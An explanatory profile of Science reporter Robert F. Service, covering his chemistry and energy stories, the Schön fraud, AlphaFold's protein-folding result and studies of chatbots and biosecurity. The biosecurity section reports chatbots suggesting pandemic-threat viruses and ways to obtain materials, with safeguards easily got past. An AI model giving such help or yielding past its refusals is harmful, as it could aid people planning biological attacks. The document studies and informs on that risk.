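# Robert F. Service, staff news writer at Science magazine

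## Who is Robert F. Service, and what has he covered?

Robert F. (Bob) Service is an American science journalist who joined the news staff of the weekly journal *Science* in 1994 to cover chemistry and materials. He has since also covered energy, proteins, and AI systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, that predict the shapes of proteins or help design new ones. In 2023 he wrote an article on chatbots and viruses. The 12 February 2026 issue of *Science* carried his news story about RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and how close some RNA molecules come to copying themselves.

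### From research to reporting

1619 Education's *Robert F. Service*, a short biography on a website of teaching materials, outlines his career. Service, who has reported on chemistry for three decades, majored in psychology and international studies at the University of Oregon. He then worked briefly on a research project at Oregon Health Sciences University and decided he would rather write about research than do it. So he went to New York University for a master's degree in journalism, in its Science and Environmental Reporting Program.

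In the early 1990s, Service reported on science and business for *Newsweek*. He moved to Washington, D.C., in 1994 to join *Science*. In 1999 he moved to Portland, Oregon, where he helped cover scientific institutions in the western United States in addition to his usual subjects. He has also written for *Scientific American* and *Technology Review*.

The biography is undated, so its "now" could refer to almost any year after 1999. It gives solar energy, fuel cells, artificial bone, and proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins) as examples of his topics. The absence of AI suggests the text may be old. The page calls him a "grantee" but doesn't name a grant or list any awards.

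### A newsroom inside a research journal

*Science* is an unusual place for a reporter to work, because scientists write most of each issue. According to a leaflet from its publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the journal was founded in 1880 and Thomas Edison was an early backer. The leaflet advertises both research articles and news. Researchers write the articles about their own work, and other specialists review each paper before the journal accepts it. Journalists write the news pages, which cover research and the money and politics around it.

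The issue of 29 January 2026 is fairly representative. In its news pages, Science (2026) ran a count of the scientists with doctorates who had left the US federal government, a report on seismometers buried beneath the South Pole, and a piece by Service on glowing proteins. Research articles followed, on subjects such as the vascular systems of land plants and an earthquake fault off Japan.

Staff news writers at *Science* find out what is new, often from a forthcoming paper or a scientific meeting. They ask the researchers how they did the work and other researchers whether they believe it, then explain it to readers outside the specialty. Each writer has a beat, and Service covers chemistry and materials. Jennifer Couzin-Frankel, a staff writer since 2002, covers biomedical and clinical research, misconduct and ethics, according to 1619 Education's *Jennifer Couzin-Frankel*. In AAAS's *Meet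 the force for science*, a page archived in 2020, Tim Appenzeller, then the news editor, said the section's purpose was to cover science for scientists and other people who care about it "in an honest and complete way."

*Science* reporters often write about papers that *Science* has published, which is awkward. Service's RNA story, for example, covered a *Science* paper by E. Gianni and colleagues. Every article in the journal, including news, is signed, and a standing notice tells readers that articles "reflect the individual views of the authors" and not official positions of AAAS. Service is therefore answerable for what he writes, but by convention most of the judgments in a news story belong to the people he quotes, so the story isn't a statement of his own opinions.

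### Fuel and water out of the air

Much of Service's energy reporting is about the problem of turning carbon dioxide and water back into fuel. Both are left over when a fuel burns, and both are cheap and plentiful. They are also very stable, so converting them takes at least as much energy as the burning released. Anyone attempting it has to find a source for that energy and waste as little of it as possible.

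Service (2015), in *Tailpipe to Tank*, described one attempt, a solar reactor that Stuart Licht and colleagues built at George Washington University. It uses the energy in sunlight to convert carbon dioxide and water into carbon monoxide and hydrogen. In its simplest form, with oxygen as the leftover, the chemistry is

CO₂ + H₂O → CO + H₂ + O₂

Chemists can then join the carbon monoxide and hydrogen into liquid hydrocarbons, the family of molecules that includes gasoline and diesel.

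getAbstract, a company that sells summaries of books and articles, lists three later articles with their dates on its page *Robert F. Service*. One of them, *Liquid Sunshine* (2018), was about making ammonia from sun, air and water, and the idea that this could turn Australia into a renewable energy superpower. Ammonia contains no carbon. Its nitrogen comes from the air and its hydrogen from water, and because it turns liquid under modest pressure, a sunny country could use it to export solar energy by tanker.

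*Quest for Fire* (2019) followed Rob McGinnis, a chemical engineer whose start-up, Prometheus, set out to make gasoline from air, water and electricity. getAbstract summarizes the main steps. First, an electric current and a copper catalyst (a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up) turn carbon dioxide and water into alcohols. The current supplies electrons, the water supplies hydrogen, and the alcohols store part of the electrical energy in their bonds. But the alcohols come out mixed with water. Distillation is the usual way to separate them, but boiling a large volume of dilute alcohol can use up much of the energy one hoped to save. McGinnis contributed a filter made with nanotubes, tubes a few billionths of a meter across, that separates out the water. The alcohols then have to lose their oxygen and link up into the longer molecules of gasoline, a conversion chemists have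 known since the 1970s.

A car burning this gasoline emits carbon dioxide like any other, but the carbon was recently taken from the air, so the cycle adds little overall if the electricity comes from a clean source. With coal power, making the fuel would be worse than pumping oil because every step loses some energy.

The third article, *Crystalline Nets Snare Water and Make Fuel from Thin Air* (2019), covered metal-organic frameworks, or MOFs. These are crystals in which carbon-based molecules link metal atoms into a rigid net full of tiny, identical pores. Chemists can control which molecules the pores will hold by choosing the metal and the linking molecules. Service credited Omar Yaghi, of the University of California, Berkeley, with the first MOF, in 1995, and wrote that chemists had since made tens of thousands. Early MOFs were expensive and fell apart quickly. Yaghi and others then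 learned that metals with a higher charge form stronger bonds, and that a well-chosen architecture can shield the weak bonds from the molecules inside.

To collect water, the user leaves the crystals open to the desert air at night, when water molecules settle in the pores. In the morning the user closes the container, and the sun warms it. The heat drives the water out of the crystals as vapor, which then condenses into liquid.

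Service describes how this went from curiosity to product mostly through the cost of the metal and the amount of water collected. Yaghi's 2014 material used zirconium, which cost $160 a kilogram. Its successor, MOF-303, used aluminum, which cost $3 a kilogram. In an Arizona test, a kilogram of MOF-303 gave about 0.2 liters of water a day. Because the pores fill and empty within minutes, Yaghi's group then used a solar-powered fan and heater to put the crystals through dozens of cycles a day instead of one, raising the yield to as much as 1.3 liters. Yaghi expected to reach 8 to 10, and his company promised a machine within about a year that would make 22,500 liters a day, enough for a small village.

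Producing 22,500 liters a day would take about 17 metric tons of MOF at 1.3 liters per kilogram, and more than two tons at 10 liters. The aluminum would be cheap at $3 a kilogram, but that price excludes the carbon-based rods and the work of making the crystals, and larger fans, heaters and solar panels would be needed too. Service attributed the forecasts to Yaghi and the company. He also quoted other chemists, including Omar Farha of Northwestern University, who said the field's promise "has become a reality." Farha also works on MOFs, so he is well informed but not quite disinterested. The reviewer for getAbstract's *Crystalline Nets Snare Water and Make Fuel from Thin Air* was inspired, and credited Service with reviving the excitement that MOFs had stirred in the 1990s. The excitement about the science, at least, has held up, since Yaghi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work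 on these materials.

### The Schön case

In 2002 Service covered one of the big fraud stories in physics on his materials beat. It concerned Jan Hendrik Schön, a 32-year-old physicist at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent. Bell Labs had hired him in 1998 to study organic semiconductors, carbon-based crystals that carry electric current under some conditions. Working with Bertram Batlogg, the head of solid-state physics research there, and the crystal grower Christian Kloc, Schön reported a way to push large currents into such crystals. A run of spectacular results followed, including superconductivity (current flowing with no resistance) and laserlike behavior.

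The trouble began when physicists noticed that graphs in two *Science* papers and one *Nature* paper looked alike, as Durrani (2002) recounted in *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*. Measurements on different devices should differ at least in their random noise, so curves that match too well are a warning sign. Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct* reported that Schön had, with few exceptions, applied the key insulating layers, made the measurements and written the papers himself. The machine he used for the layers was in his old doctoral laboratory in Konstanz, Germany.

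Service wrote at least two reports on the affair for *Science* that year. *"Science Fair" Deception and Competition in Scientific Review*, a later article on the case, cites both. One reported that pioneering physics papers were under suspicion. The other, *Bell Labs Fires Star Physicist Found Guilty of Forging Data*, came after an outside panel led by the Stanford physicist Malcolm Beasley released its findings on 25 September.

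In that second report, Service wrote that Schön had faked results in at least 17 published papers. Durrani reported that Schön was found guilty on 16 of 24 charges. The numbers need not conflict, since one charge can cover more than one paper. The panel cleared Schön's coauthors of misconduct but did not settle whether his other papers were sound, or whether his coauthors, the journals or their referees should have caught him sooner. Service raised both questions, and the second concerned *Science*'s own checking, since it had printed two of the papers that first raised suspicion.

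Service cited two physicists who drew opposite lessons from the Schön case. Lydia Sohn of Princeton, one of the first to point out the apparent manipulation, thought it showed that science's checks and balances work. Paul McEuen of Cornell was less reassured. Had Schön been "a little less blatant," McEuen said, "he could have succeeded." Service didn't side with either of them. In his own voice, he called the case "one of the most extensive cases of scientific misconduct in modern history" and compared Schön to Icarus.

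This is partly investigative reporting. Physicists found the matching graphs and Beasley's panel established the fraud, so Service's earlier report is the better example. He published it before there was any verdict, and it was about a star of the field whose work his own journal had published.

### Why a chemistry reporter writes about proteins

The 1997 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, awarded three years after Service joined *Science*, illustrates why proteins belong on a chemistry beat as well as a biology one.

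A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that cells link together from a standard set of twenty. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely sets what the protein can do because it determines which other molecules fit against it and where. Proteins carry out many of a cell's functions. Proteins that act as catalysts, as copper does in McGinnis's process, are called enzymes.

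The 1997 prize honored work on the enzymes that make and use ATP, the small molecule that fuels cells. ATP carries three phosphate groups. When a cell splits off the last one, it gets energy to do work and is left with ADP, which it has to turn back into ATP. Paul Boyer and John Walker shared half the prize for explaining how an enzyme called ATP synthase does this. Hydrogen ions build up on one side of a membrane and flow back through the enzyme, much as water flows through a turbine. The flow turns a shaft in the middle of the enzyme, which forces the three pockets around it through the same cycle of shapes. Each pocket takes in ADP and phosphate, closes tightly so that they join into ATP, then opens to release it. Jens Skou received the other half for discovering an enzyme that uses ATP to pump sodium out of cells and potassium in.

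All of this is the same kind of chemistry as Licht's reactor or McGinnis's copper, in which energy goes in and a catalyst determines which bonds form. Some proteins are interesting simply as materials. Service's story in the January 2026 issue was about fluorescent proteins, which absorb light of one color and emit another. Researchers had found that magnetic fields dim them, an effect that Science said could lead to diagnostic scans resembling MRI and to drugs that doctors switch on and off from outside the body.

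Boyer had worked out ATP synthase's cycle of shapes from indirect evidence. Walker's group settled the argument over the enzyme by growing crystals of it, measuring how they scattered X-rays, and finding its three pockets in three different shapes, as Boyer's scheme required. That took years of laboratory work on a single enzyme. The group already knew the order of its amino acids, but nobody at the time could reliably compute a protein's shape from that order alone.

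## How did a chemistry reporter come to cover AI and proteins?

Service could cover AI within his existing beat. The 1619 Education biography lists proteomics among his subjects, and one of the oldest problems in protein science was predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Chemists and biologists worked on it for half a century. In 2020, the AI system AlphaFold predicted shapes well enough that many of them called the problem solved, and Service reported the result in *Science*.

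### From sequence to shape

The problem goes back to 1961, when Christian Anfinsen showed that ribonuclease, a small enzyme that cuts up RNA, could fold itself up again in a test tube after being unfolded. Rothman (2023) explains in *Starting at Go* that this mattered because it meant the sequence alone can determine the fold. The chain settles into the lowest-energy arrangement it can reach, so in principle anyone who knows the sequence can calculate the shape.

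In practice nobody could, because a chain can bend in too many ways. Even if each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. A computer that checked ten trillion of them every second would need more than 10²⁷ years, and the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old. Many proteins fold in less than a second, so they can't be trying shapes one by one.

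*The protein-folding problem, 50 years on* (2012), a review in *Science*, divides the problem into three questions: what physical code links a sequence to its shape, how proteins fold so fast, and whether a computer can predict the shape from the sequence. A program could predict the shape while leaving the first two questions largely unanswered.

Researchers can instead measure a protein's shape, as Walker's group did for ATP synthase with X-ray crystallography, but that is slow, and some proteins never form crystals. Meanwhile, reading sequences became fast and cheap because a protein's gene specifies its amino acids, so biologists ended up with far more sequences than shapes.

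Those extra sequences proved useful because they contain evolutionary clues to a protein's shape. Researchers can line up the sequences of the same protein from many species and look for amino acids that tend to change together. If those at positions 20 and 85 do, for example, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. With enough such pairs, researchers can map the contacts and model a fold that matches.

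For years the maps were poor, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. Around 2010 researchers began to analyze all the pairs at once, which separates direct links from indirect ones much better. In 2017 they added deep learning, in which a program picks up patterns from many examples, and could then estimate distances as well as contacts.

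### A contest with hidden answers

By the early 1990s some groups were already reporting rapid progress in predicting protein structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of these successes may have involved proteins whose structures the groups knew beforehand. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists set up a contest, CASP, to test such claims fairly. Experimenters provide the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet released. Other groups submit predictions, and assessors compare these with the measured structures without knowing which group sent which. CASP has run every two years since.

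In the first round, in 1994, predictions for proteins with no known relatives were essentially random, and in 1997 the *New York Times* headlined its report on the second round "Proteins 1, Computer 0." Predictions improved for a while, then progress largely stalled between 2002 and 2016. In August 2008, *Science* ran an article on folding called "Problem Solved* (*sort of)". Ken Dill and Andrej Sali of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) were among the scientists commenting in it. UCSF's *Predicting protein shape*, a short notice about the article, doesn't name the article's writer.

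CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as they can. For one particular carbon atom in each amino acid, they check how far the prediction is from the true position. They then work out the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and average the four numbers. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, roughly the size of a hydrogen atom.)

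GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a prediction puts 60% of the atoms within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, its score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75. An atom within 1 ångström is also within the three larger distances, so it counts four times, while an atom 6 ångströms off counts once. An atom 50 ångströms off adds nothing to the score but isn't penalized further. One badly placed loop therefore can't ruin the score of an otherwise good prediction, as it could if the assessors averaged the errors.

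According to Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 contest, a score of about 20 means the model is largely random. At about 50, the chain's overall path is correct, and above 80, the details are increasingly correct too.

### The November 2020 article

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, first entered CASP in 2018 and won. Its program, AlphaFold, estimated the distances between amino acids and then adjusted the chain to fit them as closely as possible. The best scores on the hardest proteins rose from around 40 to over 60 that year, partly because other leading groups were using deep learning too.

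That was still too coarse for most laboratory work. About six months later, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, decided that the team had to start again. For the next six months to a year, early versions of the new system did much worse than the old one, according to an interview that Rothman quotes.

The first AlphaFold estimated distances between amino acids in one step and built the structure in another. The second version used a single network to predict the structure from the sequence, so DeepMind could train every part of it on whether the final shape was right. The network makes a rough map of which amino acids are close together, uses the map to pick out the most informative sequences from related proteins, and uses those to improve the map. It repeats this many times, and then a second stage turns the result into 3D coordinates.

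The method was supposed to speed up experimenters' work, but it depended heavily on structures they had already measured. DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of those structures, and used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other sequences. It then trained a fresh copy on the measured and predicted structures together.

Service's *‘The game has changed.’ AI triumphs at protein folding* (2020) went online on 30 November, the day the CASP organizers announced the results, and *Science* printed it in its 4 December issue. Service reported that AlphaFold's median score was 92.4. On the hardest proteins its median was 87, 25 points ahead of the next best predictions. In MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020), David Baker of the University of Washington, whose group had borrowed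 some of DeepMind's 2018 ideas, said his new system came a "very distant second."

Service's headline quotes Andrei Lupas, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology and a judge in the contest. Service also quoted Moult, who had never expected to see this in his lifetime, and the structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan, who called the result "a stunning advance." John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, described the weaknesses of the 2018 version and what the team wanted to do next. Janet Thornton of the European Bioinformatics Institute thought the result was a beginning rather than an end. None of these five people was a skeptic, and three had run, judged or won the contest.

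To show why prediction was useful, Service pointed out that experimenters had worked out the structures of about 170,000 proteins, less than 0.1% of the more than 200 million known. Smithsonian Magazine repeated the comparison and credited him by name, with the wording "at least 200 million more to go."

The most persuasive part of his article describes a test for cheating. AlphaFold's predictions were so good that the organizers worried DeepMind had got hold of the answers. Lupas's group had X-ray data on a membrane protein from an archaeon, a type of microbe, but had failed for about ten years to work out the protein's structure. A detector records how strong the scattered X-rays are but not how their waves line up, and researchers need both. An accurate enough model of the protein can fill in the missing information.

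Lupas and his team had wanted an answer for a decade, and with AlphaFold's model they made sense of their data within half an hour. "They could not possibly have cheated on this," Lupas told Service. Nobody had the structure beforehand, so it could not have leaked. Lupas and colleagues later reported scores of about 80 for AlphaFold and about 55 for the next best groups, whose models had the right overall course but too many local errors to be useful.

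### Was the problem solved?

Service opens by saying, in his own voice, that AI "has solved one of biology's grand challenges." This is close to the subtitle of DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology." Moult was a bit more guarded in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, saying, "In some sense the problem is solved."

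But Service did specify that the challenge was *predicting* how proteins fold, and he reported some limits. AlphaFold had trouble with a protein made of 52 small repeating segments, which distort one another as they assemble. DeepMind still wanted to train it on complexes, in which several proteins work together.

Even as a claim about prediction, "solved" depends on the threshold used. Moult told Service that scores above 90 are on a par with experiment, and AlphaFold's median of 92.4 clears that. Lupas and colleagues say that models match experimental accuracy above 95, though they also describe 92.4 as in the experimental range. By MIT Technology Review's count, about a third of the predictions scored below 90. The results were still an enormous advance on 2018, and established experimental methods such as crystallography were never perfect either.

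The more serious objections are about what the score doesn't measure. Perrakis and Sixma (2021), in *AI revolutions in biology*, admired AlphaFold but warned funders not to believe that "the folding problem has been solved." As structural biologists, they have a stake in the funding, but their examples are specific.

One is hemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood. It consists of four chains, each wrapped around a heme, a small iron-containing molecule. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a single chain perfectly, although in nature the chain would never take this shape without its heme and the other chains. So the program has learned to predict the folded shape without following the physical process of folding.

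Another is Mad2, a protein that rearranges part of itself to clasp a partner, Mad1, like a safety belt. Given Mad2 alone, AlphaFold wrongly produced the clasped shape. Many proteins work by switching between shapes, and AlphaFold gave only one, with no reliable way to tell which. It also left out metal ions and other small molecules that proteins need, and Perrakis and Sixma judged it not yet accurate enough for drug discovery. AlphaFold does attach a confidence estimate to each part of a structure. It wrongly predicted that the long, flexible stalk of one protein was crumpled into a ball, but it marked the stalk as uncertain.

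Rothman raises a different worry, that AlphaFold predicts protein structures but biologists still don't understand the principles behind them. Rothman compares it to Kepler's laws, which accurately predicted the orbits of the planets before Newton found the principles that explained them.

Lupas and colleagues had already replied to some of this. They thought the basic task of getting a structure from a sequence was solved for most proteins, provided the protein has a stable fold and the program can consult the databases. They dismissed as semantics the complaint that a solution requires understanding. They agreed with the critics that AlphaFold had not worked out how proteins move, how they interact with partners or what path they take as they fold, and called it a first step.

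The reply that this is only semantics seems right for a biologist who just needs a protein's shape. It is less convincing for the whole folding problem, because the physical code and the speed of folding are real scientific questions that AlphaFold did little to settle. Service's opening sentence is reasonably accurate if one reads "predicting" strictly and applies it only to single, stably folded chains.

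DeepMind has since addressed some of the gaps. A 2021 version handled complexes of several proteins, with varying accuracy, and AlphaFold 3 added DNA, RNA and potential drugs in 2024. But in August 2026 Moult still spoke of "a whole string of these problems" that nobody has fully solved, including how proteins change shape and how other molecules bind to them (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, Scientific American).

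### Running the problem backwards

Protein designers start with a shape, or with a job such as gripping part of a virus, and look for a sequence that will have that shape or do that job. This is the reverse of prediction, which starts with a sequence and looks for its shape. Evolution has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, which leaves a lot of room for proteins that don't exist in nature.

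A designer typically sketches the path of the protein chain, then has a computer propose sequences that should be stable along that path. A prediction program can check each sequence, and the designer discards any whose predicted shape differs from the intended one, having used only some computing time. For the rest, the laboratory orders DNA that encodes the protein, puts it into bacteria or other cells, and tests what they make. Better prediction therefore makes design cheaper, though a protein with the right shape can still fail to work as intended. The same methods could also help someone design a toxin.

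Baker had worked on protein design long before AlphaFold. "We were actually kind of on the lunatic fringe for many, many years," he said after winning the Nobel Prize (Sudermann, 2024, *'Kind of a crazy idea'*). His group also worked on prediction. After the 2020 contest, but before DeepMind had published its full method, the group combined the ideas DeepMind had outlined with its own to build RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold's accuracy. The RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold papers appeared within days of each other in 2021.

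Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half for protein structure prediction. Their work relied heavily on AI, which makes Service's path from chemistry to AI look fairly natural.

In July 2022 DeepMind released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science and almost every one in Service's comparison. The number of measured structures grew much more slowly, to about 200,000 by 2023.

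DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team. Some members moved to other Google projects or to Isomorphic Labs, its drug discovery company, and Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. The database and the prediction server remain available. Moult told Scientific American that he doubted the breakup would do much harm, because other groups now do similar work. Researchers outside DeepMind have built their own versions of AlphaFold 3, and another open model, ESMFold2, came out in May 2026.

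## What has he reported about the misuse of AI in biology?

In June 2023 Service wrote an article for *Science* about a warning from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to a one-sentence summary of the article by MIT News, Esvelt was "sounding the alarm" that AI could help a person with evil intentions and no science background "design and order a virus capable of unleashing a pandemic."

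Esvelt was worried about chatbots, a different kind of AI from AlphaFold. They run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, including scientific papers. Because a chatbot can explain a specialist's work to anyone who asks, he feared it would give amateurs knowledge that only trained biologists used to have.

### An hour with the chatbots

The warning came from a classroom exercise at MIT, which Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described that month in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* ("Dual-use" technologies can do good or harm.) Esvelt conceived the study and drafted the paper. Students and instructors without a science background formed three groups of three or four, and those with graduate training in science did not take part. Each group shared one computer and had one hour to ask several chatbots, including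 GPT-4, how a non-expert might cause a pandemic. The participants could also use search engines on their own devices.

The chatbots suggested viruses that experts consider possible pandemic threats, explained in outline how scientists obtain such viruses, pointed to published laboratory instructions, and advised on finding materials and expertise. They answered most questions freely, and the groups had little trouble with the occasional refusal.

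Soice and colleagues concluded that the chatbots' safeguards were inadequate. They wanted outside experts to test new models before release, and companies that make DNA to check every order. They also wanted developers to leave the most dangerous papers out of the training data. By their preliminary estimate, these papers make up less than 1% of the biomedical literature.

Nobody in the exercise made anything, so it could not show that a novice with a chatbot can produce a virus. It also could not show how much the chatbots added, because every group used one. A group with only a search engine might have found much of the same material. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that the exercise was "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments," and they kept no detailed records. The participants had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, which probably helped them ask good questions.

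Soice and colleagues conceded that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic, and that none of the suggested viruses was especially likely to cause one. But they blamed this mainly on how little the public knows about which viruses would spread. They argued that chatbots will make such viruses widely accessible once scientists credibly identify them. That claim goes well beyond what the exercise can support. It assumes that an amateur would have enough laboratory skill, which the exercise did not test, or could get someone else to do the work.

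Esvelt is no less worried now. In *Human viruses created by AI* (2026), an interview with the Boston public broadcaster GBH, he said it was time to prepare for "a world where people can just cause pandemics at will." He also called the AI tools dual-use, because it is hard to learn how to make better vaccines without also learning things an attacker could use.

### Do chatbots help novices?

To find out what a chatbot adds, researchers need a comparison group without one. RAND, an American research organization, ran an early exercise with such a group, in which about 12 teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. The results suggested that the chatbots of the time didn't make planning any easier than it already was with the internet, according to the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*.

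Newer models have done much better on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. ("In silico" means on a computer, and "uplift" is the improvement that a tool gives its user.) The novices worked either with several chatbots or with only the internet. Ten, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions and alternated between the two conditions. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one coding task under one condition.

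Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the problem sets, and the novices with chatbots beat the experts on three. The experts had no chatbots and only 15 to 30 minutes a question, so the comparison was not entirely even. More surprisingly, the chatbots often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests the novices weren't using them as well as they could. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

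The laboratory results are much less dramatic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants did separate tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

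Only 4 of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. With only nine successes, the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling, so it does not prove that chatbots are useless in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with chatbots and 19% without. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

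The partial results lean toward some benefit. About 69% of the chatbot group succeeded in growing human cells, against 55% of the others, and the chatbot group generally got further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

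*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the trial's chat transcripts and the participants' notebooks. It focuses on one task that began with choosing materials, a step that depends on computer work rather than manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. By the new count, only 29 had a workable plan. The original count made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle, because only 12 of the 56 finished the task. Those 12 are 41% of the people with a workable plan.

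The chatbots had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, so a repeat of the trial with current models could well find a bigger effect. Rodriguez and colleagues work at RAND and at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that Esvelt listed as an affiliation in the 2023 paper. Some of Zhang's coauthors also work at SecureBio. On the other side, the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the laboratory trial. These groups all have a stake in the answer, though that doesn't invalidate the numbers.

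*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, advises against direct comparisons like the one between the 4.16 from the computer study and the 1.4 from the laboratory, because the studies measure different things. It recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. The 2023 exercise touched on the first three but didn't measure any of them.

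The review also distinguishes lone attackers, who mainly gain information and troubleshooting help and still have to do the physical work, from organized groups, which can pool their skills and equipment. This raises a problem for the warning as MIT summarizes it, which is about a single person with no science background. So far, there is much stronger evidence that chatbots give such a person expert knowledge than that they enable that person to make a virus. But the laboratory evidence comes from models that are now more than a year old.

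### Protein designers and DNA orders

In October 2023, David Baker's Institute for Protein Design hosted a summit at the University of Washington where protein designers discussed the possible misuse of their tools. In March 2024 they published a statement, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*. They said that the benefits of current AI tools for protein design "far outweigh the potential for harm," and that nobody should overstate the risks or use them as an unjustified excuse to limit open science. By April 2025 the statement had 186 signatories, including Baker.

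They argue mainly that a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which requires DNA. Many companies that sell DNA screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins and checking that the customer is legitimate. The signatories promised to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders, to evaluate their own software for risks, and to help improve the screening.

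Screening would also catch some of the amateurs Esvelt was worried about, since they would need DNA. The two sides largely agree on screening. Soice and colleagues asked for it to be universal, and the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* does too. Baker and the Harvard geneticist George Church went further in a January 2024 commentary in *Science*. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024), they wanted repositories to keep records of all synthetic DNA, which investigators would consult only in an emergency.

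The 2024 commitments are voluntary. GeekWire (2024) pointed out that the organizers did not intend to enforce them, and asked whether the commitments would have any impact. Ian Haydon, a spokesman for the institute who helped prepare the statement, replied that implementation was "the next and most important step" and that he expected scientists to work closely with funders, publishers and policymakers. *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, a commentary in an AI newsletter, welcomed the commitments but said they contained many principles and few concrete actions.

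A promise about where to shop is fairly concrete. The trouble is that it binds only people who were unlikely to misuse DNA in the first place. An attacker wouldn't sign, and could look for a company that doesn't screen. The promise may still do some good by sending business to companies that do, but IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* argues that two decades of voluntary measures have not produced enough screening. It estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for a legal requirement instead. (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.)

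In a 2025 study in *Science*, researchers found gaps in the screening of DNA orders and helped fix them, as Microsoft describes in *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

### Reporting a view and holding it

Service could report Esvelt's worry without sharing it, but that doesn't make the story neutral. Reporters and editors decide what to cover, whom to quote and what to put in the headline, and these choices can suggest a judgment to the reader.

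The choice of subject implies that the exercise was worth a reader's time despite its weak design. It doesn't imply belief in the conclusion, since a respected biologist's public warning can be news even if it turns out to be wrong.

Service's article seems to have had at least one source besides Esvelt. In *How AI Like ChatGPT Could Be Used To Launch the Next Pandemic*, Kelsey Piper (2023) wrote that *Science* had covered the exercise the week before, and repeated a remark made to the magazine by Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats: "We need better controls at all the chokepoints." Yassif was not an author of the paper, so this was an outside opinion, though from someone whose job is to prevent such attacks. Two worried sources would make a danger look more certain than one worried source and one skeptic. But Esvelt and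 Yassif are also natural people to ask, and quoting them doesn't reveal what Service thought.

Headlines can overstate a story. The Decoder covered the same exercise under the headline *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, though nobody had created a virus. Science|Business was more careful and reported that the chatbots' instructions were incomplete. Editors often write headlines, so even a lurid one is poor evidence of the reporter's opinion.

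Piper made the same point about incomplete instructions, but also argued for better controls, including mandatory screening by all DNA companies. Piper didn't attribute this view to anyone else, so it is Piper's own. Service likewise took a position in 2020, when he wrote in his own voice that AI had solved a grand challenge. In MIT's summary of his 2023 article, only Esvelt takes a position.
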